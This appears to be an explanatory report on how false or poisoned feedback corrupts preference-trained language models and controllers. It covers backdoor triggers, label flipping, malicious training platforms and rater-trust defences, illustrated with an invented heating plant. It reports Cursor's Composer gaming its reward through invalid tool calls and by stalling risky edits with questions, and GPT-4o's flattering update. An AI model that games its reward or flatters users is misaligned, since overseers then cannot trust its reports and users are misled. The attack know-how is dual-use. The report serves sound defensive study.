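Without a trigger, the attack needed far more false labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels even when they chose them carefully, and this had roughly the same effect as flipping 50% at random. They call 25% impractical. When half the labels are flipped at random, the data no longer show which answers are less harmful. In that case, the model may have missed out on its safety training rather than learned a behaviour that the attacker chose.

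To select the most influential comparisons, an attacker needs the clean dataset and a model already trained on it, which a data engineer might have but a rater would not. These comparisons also differ between models, so an attack prepared for one model might not work on another. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either.

DPO looks more fragile than RLHF here, because selecting influential comparisons greatly strengthened the attack on DPO but not Rando and Tramèr's attack on RLHF. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages protects RLHF. The theory of added comparisons suggested that RLHF is more fragile than DPO under some attacks, but it concerns a different attacker. Neither result shows which method a plant should prefer.

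### A training platform that changes its customers' labels

Many organisations collect their own labels but use someone else's software to train on them. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied what happens if that software is malicious. Their simulated platform looks for comparisons on a topic the attacker cares about, flips some of their labels, and trains as usual. Customers working on other topics get normal results.

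The test used 6,192 of Anthropic's comparisons, a quarter of which involved hate speech. With DistilBERT, a small language model, as the reward model, accuracy was 65.7% on clean data, 63.7% when the platform flipped a quarter of the hate-speech labels (about 6% of the whole dataset), and 59.1% when it flipped all of them. With GPT-2, accuracy was 66.7% on clean data, 65.6% with a quarter of the hate-speech labels flipped, and 66.0% with half flipped, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

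Entezami and Naseh then trained three versions of GPT-2 with the corrupted reward models. A clean reward model generally gave the resulting answers lower scores, but the pattern varied with model size. All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the main experiments tested no defence.

The experiment resembles the plant's problem because it concentrates on one subject. Reversing every label on that subject lowered the DistilBERT model's overall accuracy by less than seven points. If the plant hired a contractor to train its model, someone there could reverse the boiler-wear labels after honest operators had supplied them. The operators' records would look perfect. To find the change, the plant would have to keep its own copy of the labels and compare it with the data used in training.

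### Votes from ordinary users

Chatbot users have less access than engineers but, unlike many raters, they write their own prompts. Entezami and Naseh describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which users with no special access influenced the preference data and the reward model by putting certain keywords into their prompts.

Hilel and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote answers up or down. Training on this one user's votes persistently changed the model's behaviour, including in conversations that did not contain the user's prompts.

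The result matters for controllers that let operators set up the situations they judge. Operators who can request a particular kind of schedule and then rate it have some of the same power as the chatbot user, while those who are shown two schedules chosen by the plant's software can only pick one. If operators can make such requests, limiting votes per account may not be enough protection, and the plant would also need a record of who requested each comparison.

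### What raters, users and engineers can do

This table lists the main results for the finished language models. The second column describes the access an attacker would need in practice, because the published percentages are easy to misread without that information.

| Study | Access needed | Share corrupted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random flips | Labels only, from many raters | 50% | Generally more harmful answers |
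| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | About 5% | A trigger unlocks harmful answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Labels, with a view of the whole dataset | 5% | 73% of answers become longer |
| Wu and colleagues | Labels, with a view of the whole dataset | 1% | The model picks the target response 93% of the time |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | New answers and labels | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
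| Fu and colleagues, edited answers | Prompts and answers | 3% | Mentions rise by under 1 to 82 points |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with a trigger | Prompts, labels and a model trained on clean data | 0.5% | Similar harm to 4% chosen at random |
| Entezami and Naseh | Control of the training software | About 6% to 25% | Answers generally score lower |

A rater is in the weakest position to carry out these attacks. Wang and colleagues selected the 5% of labels they flipped from the entire dataset. Each of the plant's twenty operators supplies 5% of the weekly labels, at least the share that several of these attacks needed, but he can flip only the comparisons that reach him, and many of those may have no bearing on what he wants to change.

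This protection is weaker when a small group does most of the labelling. Wu and colleagues point out that about 70 people labelled the full version of their safety dataset, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of it. Someone who buys or rents a rater's account gets that rater's share of the labelling, and can get a larger share by using several accounts.

An engineer who can edit stored data doesn't have to wait for suitable comparisons. He can search the whole dataset, change labels under other people's names and, in some systems, alter the text as well. Most of the results at or below 1% assume roughly this level of access. They give a plant with limited money for security a reason to control write access to the label store before spending much on watching individual operators.

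### Why some attacks need so few labels

The figures are low partly because some experiments stop at the reward model. Rando and Tramèr needed only a tenth as much data to corrupt their reward model as to change the finished chatbot. During PPO the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator no longer chooses what gets compared. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may tolerate some false labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

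The model also has to produce a behaviour before reinforcement learning can reward it. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who corrupted only the reward model would probably succeed only if the clean language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. This may explain why writing prompts or answers helps an attacker so much. In the plant, operators who favour cold starts can have much more effect if the controller already proposes them every week than if it never does.

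Repetition explains much of the 0.3% result. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to their dataset's limited set of prompts and responses, which makes the same response appear in many comparisons. Flipped labels on that response all push in the same direction. The plant's trade-off comparisons also repeat nearly the same choice, a hundred times a week. The low figure may therefore be more relevant to the plant's boiler-wear comparisons than to an assistant that answers questions on every subject.

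The attacks differ in their aims too. Wu and colleagues promoted a single response, while Rando and Tramèr wanted harmful answers to any request. Making a chatbot wordy is different again, since length is a simple feature that every answer has. At a plant, a narrow change in the controller's behaviour, such as slightly more cold starts, would probably take fewer false labels than a general collapse.

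The same attack, with the same share of false data, affects some models much more than others, as the wide range of results in PoisonBench shows. Fu and colleagues suggest that training data, architecture and training method may explain the differences, but their experiments do not separate these causes.

Within one model, more corrupted data generally had a larger effect. Fu and colleagues varied the corrupted share of the data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose roughly linearly with that share. They found no sharp threshold, so a developer can't pick a percentage below which false labels are harmless.

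### Defences

The most common defence in these experiments is to remove training examples that look unusual, but it works badly. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of examples that their model fit worst. This weakened the attack slightly, reducing the share of longer answers from 73% to 65%, but it also damaged the safety training, raising the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%.

Wu and colleagues tested three defenses: a similar filter, a statistical test for outliers, and ALIBI, which adds noise to the labels to limit each label's influence. None made much difference to the language-model attack, even with only 0.3% of the labels flipped. Pathmanathan and colleagues had no more success with outlier tests or with grouping examples by their effect on training. Removing the examples that the model fit most easily caught about 60% of the selected false labels in one test, but it missed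 most of those chosen at random.

Honest disagreement may be one reason false labels are hard to filter out. Even the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on clean data disagreed with the human choice in about 27% of test comparisons. A filter that looks for surprising labels will flag thousands of honest ones in a dataset of that size, and only 212 false ones if the attacker has corrupted 0.5%.

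Changing the training algorithm helped slightly. In one PoisonBench experiment, the average damage was 30.0 points with DPO, 28.6 with a version of DPO built for noisy labels, and 22.7 with IPO, a related method designed to reduce overfitting. The small gain from the noisy-label version is roughly what the theory would predict, since corrections for random mistakes don't suit errors that all serve one purpose.

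The more promising suggestions concern how people collect and use the data. Rando and Tramèr propose that one annotator write the prompt and another choose between the answers, which would stop a single person from adding a trigger and rewarding the result. Wu and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a small share of the work, asking several people about each item, and taking the majority answer. In the plant, three operators could judge every trade-off comparison, which would either triple the work or cut the number of comparisons to a third. Two colluding operators on the same panel could still outvote the third.

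Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest training the reward model and fine-tuning the language model on different data. They tested this only in part, by using a clean reward model to select among answers from a corrupted language model. The reward model rarely selected the planted answers until they made up most of the options. This is encouraging, but they did not retrain the language model on the selected answers to see whether it recovered.

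### Drift without a dishonest rater

If the plant's controller runs more cold starts every month, sabotage is only one possible cause. Work in 2026 on *alignment tampering* found that a model's own outputs can bias the labels that honest raters give. The raters report their real preferences, but the options they are shown lead training in a direction nobody chose.

Suppose the controller's schedules with cold starts also keep water temperatures unusually steady. Operators who value the steadiness will pick those schedules, and every pick also counts as a vote for cold starts. The next version produces more of these schedules, and the operators approve those too. After a few months, the labels could show the same steady movement towards A that a bribed operator would cause. Honest votes contributed to a milder problem in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT after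 an update that made more use of users' ratings.

A provenance record would help the plant tell these cases apart. If the change comes from two accounts while the other eighteen stay the same, the plant has reason to look at those accounts. If all twenty operators change together, it should first examine the schedules they have been comparing. Neither pattern is proof, because two operators may have moved to a shift with different problems, and an insider who controls the schedules could change the feedback from all twenty at once.

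The timing of the change is also poor evidence. In each of three rounds, the language model in *Best-of-Venom* generated answers and trained on the ones the reward model rated highest. In most cases the behaviour that the false labels favoured became more common with each round, although nobody added more false labels. A controller could likewise keep drifting after the responsible person had left, if the plant kept optimising it against the same reward model.

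### Limits of the experiments

The published experiments are small. Wu and colleagues ran their language-model test only once because of its cost, though they repeated their other tests five times. The models in the experiments described in detail here have at most about 14 billion parameters, and several have fewer than one billion. PoisonBench found no consistent effect of size within that range, so its results give little basis for predicting what would happen in a much larger model.

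The way researchers measure harm adds some uncertainty. Most score the answers with another model, either a reward model trained on clean data or a commercial chatbot, because human judges cost more. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that a reward model may not capture everything people care about, and theirs agreed with the human labels only about two-thirds of the time.

A more serious gap for the plant is that these datasets are fixed. The researchers corrupted them once and then trained, so the experiments don't show what happens when an insider changes a few labels every week. The experiments also had no supervisors who might notice something odd and no gold items mixed into the work. Rando and Tramèr state that they assumed no quality checks at all. The results can show how much false data it takes to change a model, but not how long an insider would last before being caught.

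Fixed data also don't show how honest raters would react to an attack. Rando and Tramèr used answers that Anthropic had collected from other models, and they warn that an attack might develop differently if people were rating the model under attack. In the plant, the other nineteen operators would see the extra cold starts in the next week's comparisons and could vote against them.

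## Experiments with false feedback in robots and process controllers

Some robot experiments can show how false labels change the behaviour that people judge next, unlike the language-model experiments, which used fixed datasets. In these robot experiments, the controller learns from one batch of comparisons, then tries out what it has learned and so produces new behaviour for the next batch, much as the heating plant does every week. The robots are simulated, and the false labels come from software rather than people.

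### Process controllers that learn from comparisons

The heating plant is an invented example, but researchers have built similar controllers. *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Shi and Jones, 2025) describes one that heats a simulated commercial building. At the end of each day, the occupant answers a single question about whether that day was better than the one before.

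A conventional controller adjusts the radiator valve every 15 minutes, planning 16 hours ahead from forecasts of the weather and the price of heat. The answers affect the valve only by changing two of the controller's settings. One is the minimum daytime temperature, which can range from 20 to 26°C. The other is a price threshold above which that minimum drops to 20°C.

After each answer, the algorithm works out which descriptions of the occupant's tastes fit the answers so far. It then looks for the settings that, at the current outdoor temperature, would improve most on the previous day if the most favourable of those descriptions were true. In one simulation, the occupant cared only about cost. On day 44 the algorithm tried a higher minimum and the heating bill rose, so the occupant preferred the next day, which cost less.

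The algorithm received about 60 answers over two months. It cut costs by up to 18.6% compared with a standard controller, and a different simulated occupant, who cared only about comfort, was up to 23% better off. With so few answers, all from one person, each matters a great deal, and nobody else's can offset a false one. The minimum temperature is restricted in advance to between 20 and 26°C, so false answers could waste energy or leave people chilly but could not push it outside that range.

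Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, worked at TU Dortmund on a harder process, a simulated reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. They began with a neural network that imperfectly imitated a conventional controller. A process expert then compared ten-minute clips of the reactor's behaviour. The researchers turned some of the expert's habits into automatic rules, such as rejecting any clip in which the biomass exceeded a safety limit. The expert judged the comparisons that the rules didn't settle, including the choice between making more penicillin now and growing more microorganisms to make it later, a trade-off similar to that between fuel cost and boiler wear.

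Retraining on the 2,133 resulting labels improved the network. On a score that mainly measures penicillin, the best retrained version reached 106.8, compared with 96.4 before retraining and 116.2 for the conventional controller. The best retrained version never broke the biomass limit in 100 test runs.

Clip length strongly affected the results. With twenty-minute clips, the expert often chose the reactor with more biomass because its faster penicillin production was visible. The highest-scoring controller trained on those labels reached 111.5 but broke the limit 283 times. Someone who sets the clip length can therefore change a controller without any false labels, much as a scheduler can by choosing who sees which item. Someone who edits an automatic rule can change every label it produces. A provenance record should cover both the clip length and the automatic rules.

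The training method also affected how often the controller broke the limit. A controller trained with a relative of DPO on the original ten-minute labels scored 112.2 but broke the limit 1,857 times, usually by a tiny amount. Plant operators therefore can't assume that someone has falsified the labels when a controller starts to exceed its limits.

In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learned the objective of a *predictive controller*, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead and chooses the plan that best meets that objective. They tested the method on a simulated set of masses joined by springs, with a hidden formula making the comparisons in place of a human. With 60 comparisons, the controller performed about 11% worse on average than one that used the hidden formula itself, and with 1,000 it performed 1.3% worse.

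The learned weights often looked quite different from the hidden ones, even when the behaviour was nearly the same. An auditor who inspected only the weights could mistake a sound objective for a corrupted one, so comparing the controllers' behaviour is safer. The design can also keep physical limits separate from the learned objective, so that false labels change what the controller aims for but not how hard it may run the equipment.

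In the fastest of these designs, each answer changes the control input itself. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Wang, Xu and Jones (2025) add a small random change to the input and ask the user whether things are better than one step earlier. If so, the controller moves the input in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves the input the opposite way. The move is always the same size, 0.1 units in one of their tests.

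The proof shows that a plant that settles quickly enough remains stable under this scheme and that the input ends up close to the user's ideal. The second part assumes that the answers reflect that ideal, with some random error. A fixed step limits the effect of one false answer, but a long run of them can still move the input a long way, the simplest form of slow drift.

### Learning whom to trust

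None of those four studies tests deliberately false answers. Researchers usually test those with simulated robots. In 2024, several groups proposed ways to make robot learning less sensitive to bad labels, including R3M, a training loss that reduces the influence of erroneous comparisons, and RIME, which looks for comparisons that are probably wrong. These methods evaluate each comparison separately and don't track how reliable each person's comparisons have been.

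Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give every rater a trust value, α, which the system learns together with the reward model. It enters the Bradley-Terry formula as a multiplier:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

If A scores 1.10 higher than the other option, a rater with a trust of 1 should choose A 75% of the time. At a trust of 0, the rate is 50%, so the rater's choices give no information about the scores. At a trust of −1, it is 25%, so the rater tends to choose the worse option.

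Training starts with the same small positive trust for everyone and a reward model that scores all behaviour equally. The first update is therefore an ordinary vote. Once the reward model begins to favour some behaviour, each new label changes its rater's trust in proportion to

(label − predicted probability) × (R(A) − R(B))

where the label is 1 for A and 0 for B. Take a rater with a trust of 1 and a lead of 1.10 for A. A vote for A raises the trust by 0.25 × 1.10, or about 0.28 units, while a vote for B lowers it by about 0.83. Someone who chooses A three times in four stays where he is. Someone who chooses at random drifts towards zero, and someone who usually picks the worse option ends up below zero. The learner then reads his vote for B as evidence for A.

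The system rescales the trust values so that their largest absolute value is always 1. It also gives less weight to raters whose trust is near zero, which stops random answers from disturbing the reward model while the system is still estimating each rater's trust.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: two kinds of locomotion, opening a door, and sweeping an object into place. In the main tests, three raters were reliable and the fourth had reversed preferences. Each rater judged different pairs of clips, so the system could not take a majority vote on each pair.

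On the sweeping task, the robot trained with the new method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward. The same learning system without trust values had a success rate close to zero, and RIME's was about half the new method's. On one of the locomotion tasks, the new method scored about 800, while the best alternative scored 570.

The ordinary system failed even though only a quarter of the raters were adversarial. In theory, that share should halve the lead of the better behaviour without reversing it. Halving the lead was evidently enough to cause failure on a task where the robot rarely succeeds by chance.

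### Why a consistent adversary can be useful

When a rater who answered at random replaced the adversary, every method learned the sweeping task, as the theory of random mistakes suggests, and the new method's advantage shrank. But if the system can learn which raters to trust, the adversary may be more useful than the random rater, because someone who reliably picks the worse option also reveals the better one.

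On a walking task, a robot trained on 500 comparisons from two reliable raters and three random ones scored 263. It scored 533 when an adversary replaced one of the random raters. This replacement raised the score in three of the four pairs of settings that Hosseini and colleagues could compare with few comparisons. The average gain was 98 points with 500 comparisons and 36 with 1,000, and it had disappeared by 3,000. They ran each setting only five times, so the result for any single pair is uncertain.

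The method fails when adversaries outnumber reliable raters. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the system cannot tell from the labels alone which version is right, and the first vote determines which one it adopts. In tests without a robot, the system found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it chose the wrong direction in all 200 runs, gave the reliable rater negative trust and reversed his labels.

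Hosseini and colleagues also tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a group of ten. The system was correct about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries, and did no better than chance when the numbers were equal. Random raters made little difference, so the reliable ones did not need to be a majority of the whole group. The starting scores mattered more than the random raters did. When they were large and random instead of equal, three reliable raters and one adversary produced the right direction in only 36% of runs.

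More data doesn't correct a wrong direction, and in the walking test extra comparisons brought little improvement when adversaries dominated. The paper suggests looking for evidence outside the ratings. A few gold items, which have trusted answers, could show which of the two versions was inverted.

An honest minority is also at risk. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override valid preferences when people disagree about what they want. If three of the heating plant's operators knew from experience how cold starts damage boilers, and the other seventeen thought mainly about fuel, the system might learn to reverse the three operators' labels. A plant should therefore talk to a rater whose trust score turns negative before reversing his labels.

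### An operator who is false on a few comparisons

An insider at the plant would have little reason to reverse every label. He might care only about boiler wear and answer honestly about everything else. Hosseini and colleagues did not test a rater who falsified only one kind of comparison. In their closest test, a rater reversed either a quarter or half of his labels at random. The system's trust in him settled slightly above zero in the first case and around zero in the second. The system still learned the right direction, but it gave his labels little weight instead of reversing them.

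Their equations give some idea of what would happen if one of the twenty operators answered honestly on his 45 routine comparisons each week but always chose B on the five about boiler wear. Honest operators pick the higher-scoring option 75% of the time on routine matters and choose A 70% of the time on boiler wear. Trust in this operator would settle at about 0.8, compared with 1 for an honest colleague. The system would discount his honest and false labels equally, by a little, and would never reverse any of them.

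Six such operators would lose almost no trust by disagreeing with their colleagues about boilers. Their thirty labels would be just enough to give B a majority in the first vote, so the reward model would give A and B nearly the same score. A label changes a rater's trust in proportion to the difference between those scores. The six operators' honest answers on routine matters would keep their trust high.

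Hosseini and colleagues mention trust that varies with the situation as future work, but trying to fix the problem with a separate trust value for each subject could make it worse in this example. Once B had its narrow majority, the operators who always chose B would look like the plant's most reliable judges of boiler wear, because they would always agree with the learned preference. Learned trust is a reasonable defence against careless raters and people who are wrong about everything, but a plant should not rely on it to protect a single sensitive subject.

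### How good are honest corrections?

An auditor can see what the operator did and what the machine was about to do, which may make corrections easier to check than preferences. But honest corrections are often poor, so a poor correction doesn't show that the operator meant to mislead the system.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, asked eight people familiar with remote control of robots to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The participants could take over whenever they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. For each correction, the researchers compared the person's action with the one the robot would have taken. They judged each action by how quickly an expert controller, trained separately on the task, could have finished the task after it.

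The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After a typical corrective action, the task would take about three times as long to finish as after the best one, compared with about twice as long for ordinary demonstrations, in which a person does the whole task. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control.

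Participants could make these errors without being careless. They steered with a simplified controller and watched two camera views. Some also had a different plan from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Either plan could work, but switching between them wastes time. The measure counts such a switch as an error because it compares everyone with one expert controller.

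The timing of takeovers was also hard to predict. People mostly stepped in after the robot had stopped making progress, not after a single bad move. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model of this habit that caught 61% of interventions in new data, but fewer than one in five of the moments it flagged were real interventions. An auditor who used such a model to find suspicious takeovers would also pick out many honest ones.

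The learning method Q-OIL treats corrections as hints about what to try, rather than as examples to copy exactly. It adds a small bonus to the estimated value of corrected actions, and the bonus loses influence as people intervene less. Q-OIL worked better than several other methods with real participants, and its advantage was largest when the simulated supervisors were weakest. However, it assumes that people stop intervening once the robot does well.

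### Takeovers on real roads

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 11,162 recordings of drivers taking over from an automated driving system in three Chinese cities. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. Some drivers reacted too late, and others took over when the car's plan was reasonable.

The researchers tested each updated system on 587 difficult situations reconstructed from other recordings. The original system handled 70.9% of them. Copying the drivers directly raised this to 75.3%, so even imperfect corrections helped overall. But in situations where another car cut in, the success rate fell from 86.9% to 84.9%.

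A third version did better by changing some of the examples before training on them. For each moment shortly before a takeover, the researchers generated alternatives to the recorded path. Some started the driver's correction up to two and a half seconds earlier, and others were variations on the car's own plans. A separate model scored the alternatives, and one replaced the recorded path if it scored clearly higher. About a third of the paths in a sample of the training data were replaced. The success rate rose to 81.6%. In a related test, replacing more than three-quarters of the paths worked slightly less well.

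Such a filter might also remove some malicious corrections, but Ren and colleagues did not test that, and it may not work because the scoring model learned from the same takeover recordings that it was meant to improve. The model treated the six seconds before any takeover as a sign that something was going wrong, so an operator who took over needlessly would teach it that good behaviour was bad. To use this method against insiders, a plant would need to train the scoring model on data from people it had other reasons to trust.

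### A fleet that shares its experience

When robots share a policy, one operator's judgement can affect many machines. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that train a common policy on tasks such as packing phones. Human corrections help train only the first version of the policy. After that, the robots learn from their own attempts, while operators reset the equipment and mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

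The system copies actions only from attempts marked successful. When an attempt is marked as a failure, the system takes about three seconds of what the robot saw before the end, searches for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet, and trains more often on those moments. This process raised the success rate on phone packing from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data.

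A false "success" is the more dangerous error because it adds bad actions to the examples that the robots copy. A false "failure" removes a good example and shifts the emphasis of training, but the robots still copy actions from attempts marked as successful. An auditor who has time to recheck only some of the marks should start with the recorded successes.

The marks are also fairly easy to recheck. The system stores the camera images from each attempt, and a second person can usually see whether a phone is in its box. The main problem is volume. Each robot finishes a phone-packing attempt about every four minutes, so 96 robots produce roughly 1,400 marks an hour. Each stored attempt includes an identifier for the software process that ran the robot, but to investigate an insider, a company would also need to know who supplied the mark.

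### Telling sabotage from honest error

None of these three studies includes anyone who gives bad corrections or marks on purpose. The nearest work that Hosseini and colleagues cite is a 2021 study by Yamagata and colleagues, in which several trainers advised a learner on what to do. Their method could make use of trainers who were consistently wrong, but such trainers are the easy case to handle, as they are with comparisons.

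The studies of honest error do show how much ordinary variation between operators an auditor would have to allow for. Suppose an operator's corrections normally beat the machine's action 61% of the time, near the middle of the range that Teegavarapu and colleagues found. If he deliberately spoiled one correction in ten, his rate would fall to about 55%. That is still better than the weakest honest participant in their study, so comparing him with his colleagues would not expose him.

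Comparing the operator's corrections with his own earlier ones would work better but take longer. An auditor who accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 400 separate corrections for an 80% chance of noticing the change. An operator who took over once per shift would need nearly two years to make that many. The auditor would also have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a new type of fault or a controller that had improved and left only the hard cases to people.

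A simulator could make each correction more informative by replaying the hours around a takeover twice, once with the operator's action and once with the controller's. Comparing the results would clearly show which action was better for fuel use or water temperature, but the plant would again have to ask its operators which was better for boiler wear.

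## What is known from deployed systems and rating work

Researchers who run experiments on false feedback know which labels are false because they created them. Companies that train on real users' reactions and paid raters' judgements don't have that advantage. The public knows about these companies' systems mostly from the companies themselves, and about the raters mostly from journalists.

### Coding tools that update within hours

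Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, learns from its users unusually fast. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how acceptances and rejections are used to train the model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the reactions used to train the next one.

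In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on other factors, such as the size of the suggestion. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

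The simplified formula also gives the effect of false rejections. If honest programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time and a sixth of all users always reject it, the overall rate falls to 25%, and showing the suggestion no longer raises the model's expected reward. If honest programmers accept it 26% of the time, about 4% of users always rejecting it would have the same effect.

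Each of Cursor's training steps needs reactions to suggestions from the current version, because the method's mathematics doesn't hold for suggestions from older ones. Cursor therefore lacks the archive of old labels that would slow down an insider at the heating plant. Its number of users protects it instead, since a programmer who triggered 10,000 requests a day would account for one request in 40,000.

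In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply a similar approach to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. The software turns users' reactions into rewards, usually within an hour of an edit, and Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a test that gave some users the new version and others the old one, the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

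Before each release, Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has got significantly worse. Such tests can miss slow drift if they compare each version only with the one before. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 in a week. If each were 0.1% worse at something, no single release would look alarming, but the loss over the week would be about 3%. Comparing each version with a fixed one from a month earlier would make the loss easier to see.

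Composer also learned to game its reward. It often has to call tools, such as one that reads a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed a change in how often Composer edited code, and the company changed the reward.

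Nobody had given false feedback in either case. Someone who looked only at the falling number of edits might still have suspected the users, so an investigator needs to examine the reward as well as the people. The monitoring was simple, and the heating plant could count cold starts in the same way without knowing how much damage each one does.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with gaming its reward, because people with real work to do will notice. This offers no protection if users give false reactions. A large user base may not always dilute false feedback either, as Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. In a company with twenty programmers, each would supply about 5% of the feedback, the same share as each operator at the heating plant.

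### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. An update that made GPT‑4o more flattering added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

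A hypothetical example shows how new weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.5 points. If the main signal's share drops to 55%, the flattering answer wins by 0.125 points, even though users' ratings are the same. An employee who can set the weights may therefore have more influence than any rater, and a log of labels would not record the change in weights.

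OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it largely because of their reactions.

That last test was less independent than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will probably do well in a trial that counts them. The heating plant would make the same mistake if it used its twenty operators' approval of each new controller as a check on their own labels.

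OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The company then said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials went well, and would give more weight to testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release checks and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in the feedback itself.

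Nobody attacked ChatGPT in this episode, but it shows that ordinary feedback can help push a deployed model in a direction its developer doesn't want, and that a large company's tests can miss the change. It doesn't show how many false ratings an attacker would need. It also doesn't show what the honest ratings did by themselves, because OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The evidence that one user's votes can change a model comes from simulations.

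The quick discovery is also weak evidence that manipulation by insiders would be caught quickly. This change was large and reached hundreds of millions of people within two days. If a bribed operator added one cold start a month to the plant's schedule, the change might never be widely noticed.

### The ENEOS chemical plant

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, uses a reinforcement learning controller to run a distillation column that purifies butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The controller has now adjusted the valves for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, sponsored that article, and most of the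 other published accounts also come from Yokogawa or its staff.

The controller learned on a simulator that the team had built from plant data. It needed only about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. Human judgement also shaped the controller during development. Engineers checked its behaviour against plant data and their own knowledge of the process, and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain what it did. For six months, operators then reviewed its recommendations and entered by hand the ones they accepted.

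In January and February 2022 the controller ran the column by itself for 35 days. The field test continued after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual operation.

It is less clear what happened to the controller after that shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same model could remain in use despite modifications to the plant. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, likewise write that the model resumed work without needing retraining. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version that began operating in April 2022, which Yokogawa had modified using information about the controller's behaviour and data analyses from ENEOS. The accounts could all be true if the old model still worked and Yokogawa replaced it anyway, though none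 of them states this.

Most important for insider risk, none of these accounts describes a controller that keeps updating itself from what operators do. Donepudi and colleagues compare the algorithm to an engineer who is "constantly learning", but their process goes from two years of plant records to a simulator, then to training and finally to installation. Plant staff told Yokogawa that they were building another model and could go straight back to the current one if the new one failed. Operators' knowledge can still reach the controller through engineers who prepare a separate new version.

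ENEOS is therefore not a real example of the heating plant's weekly learning. An insider there would have to corrupt the data or analyses used to develop the next version, and that version would presumably be tested before it ran the column.

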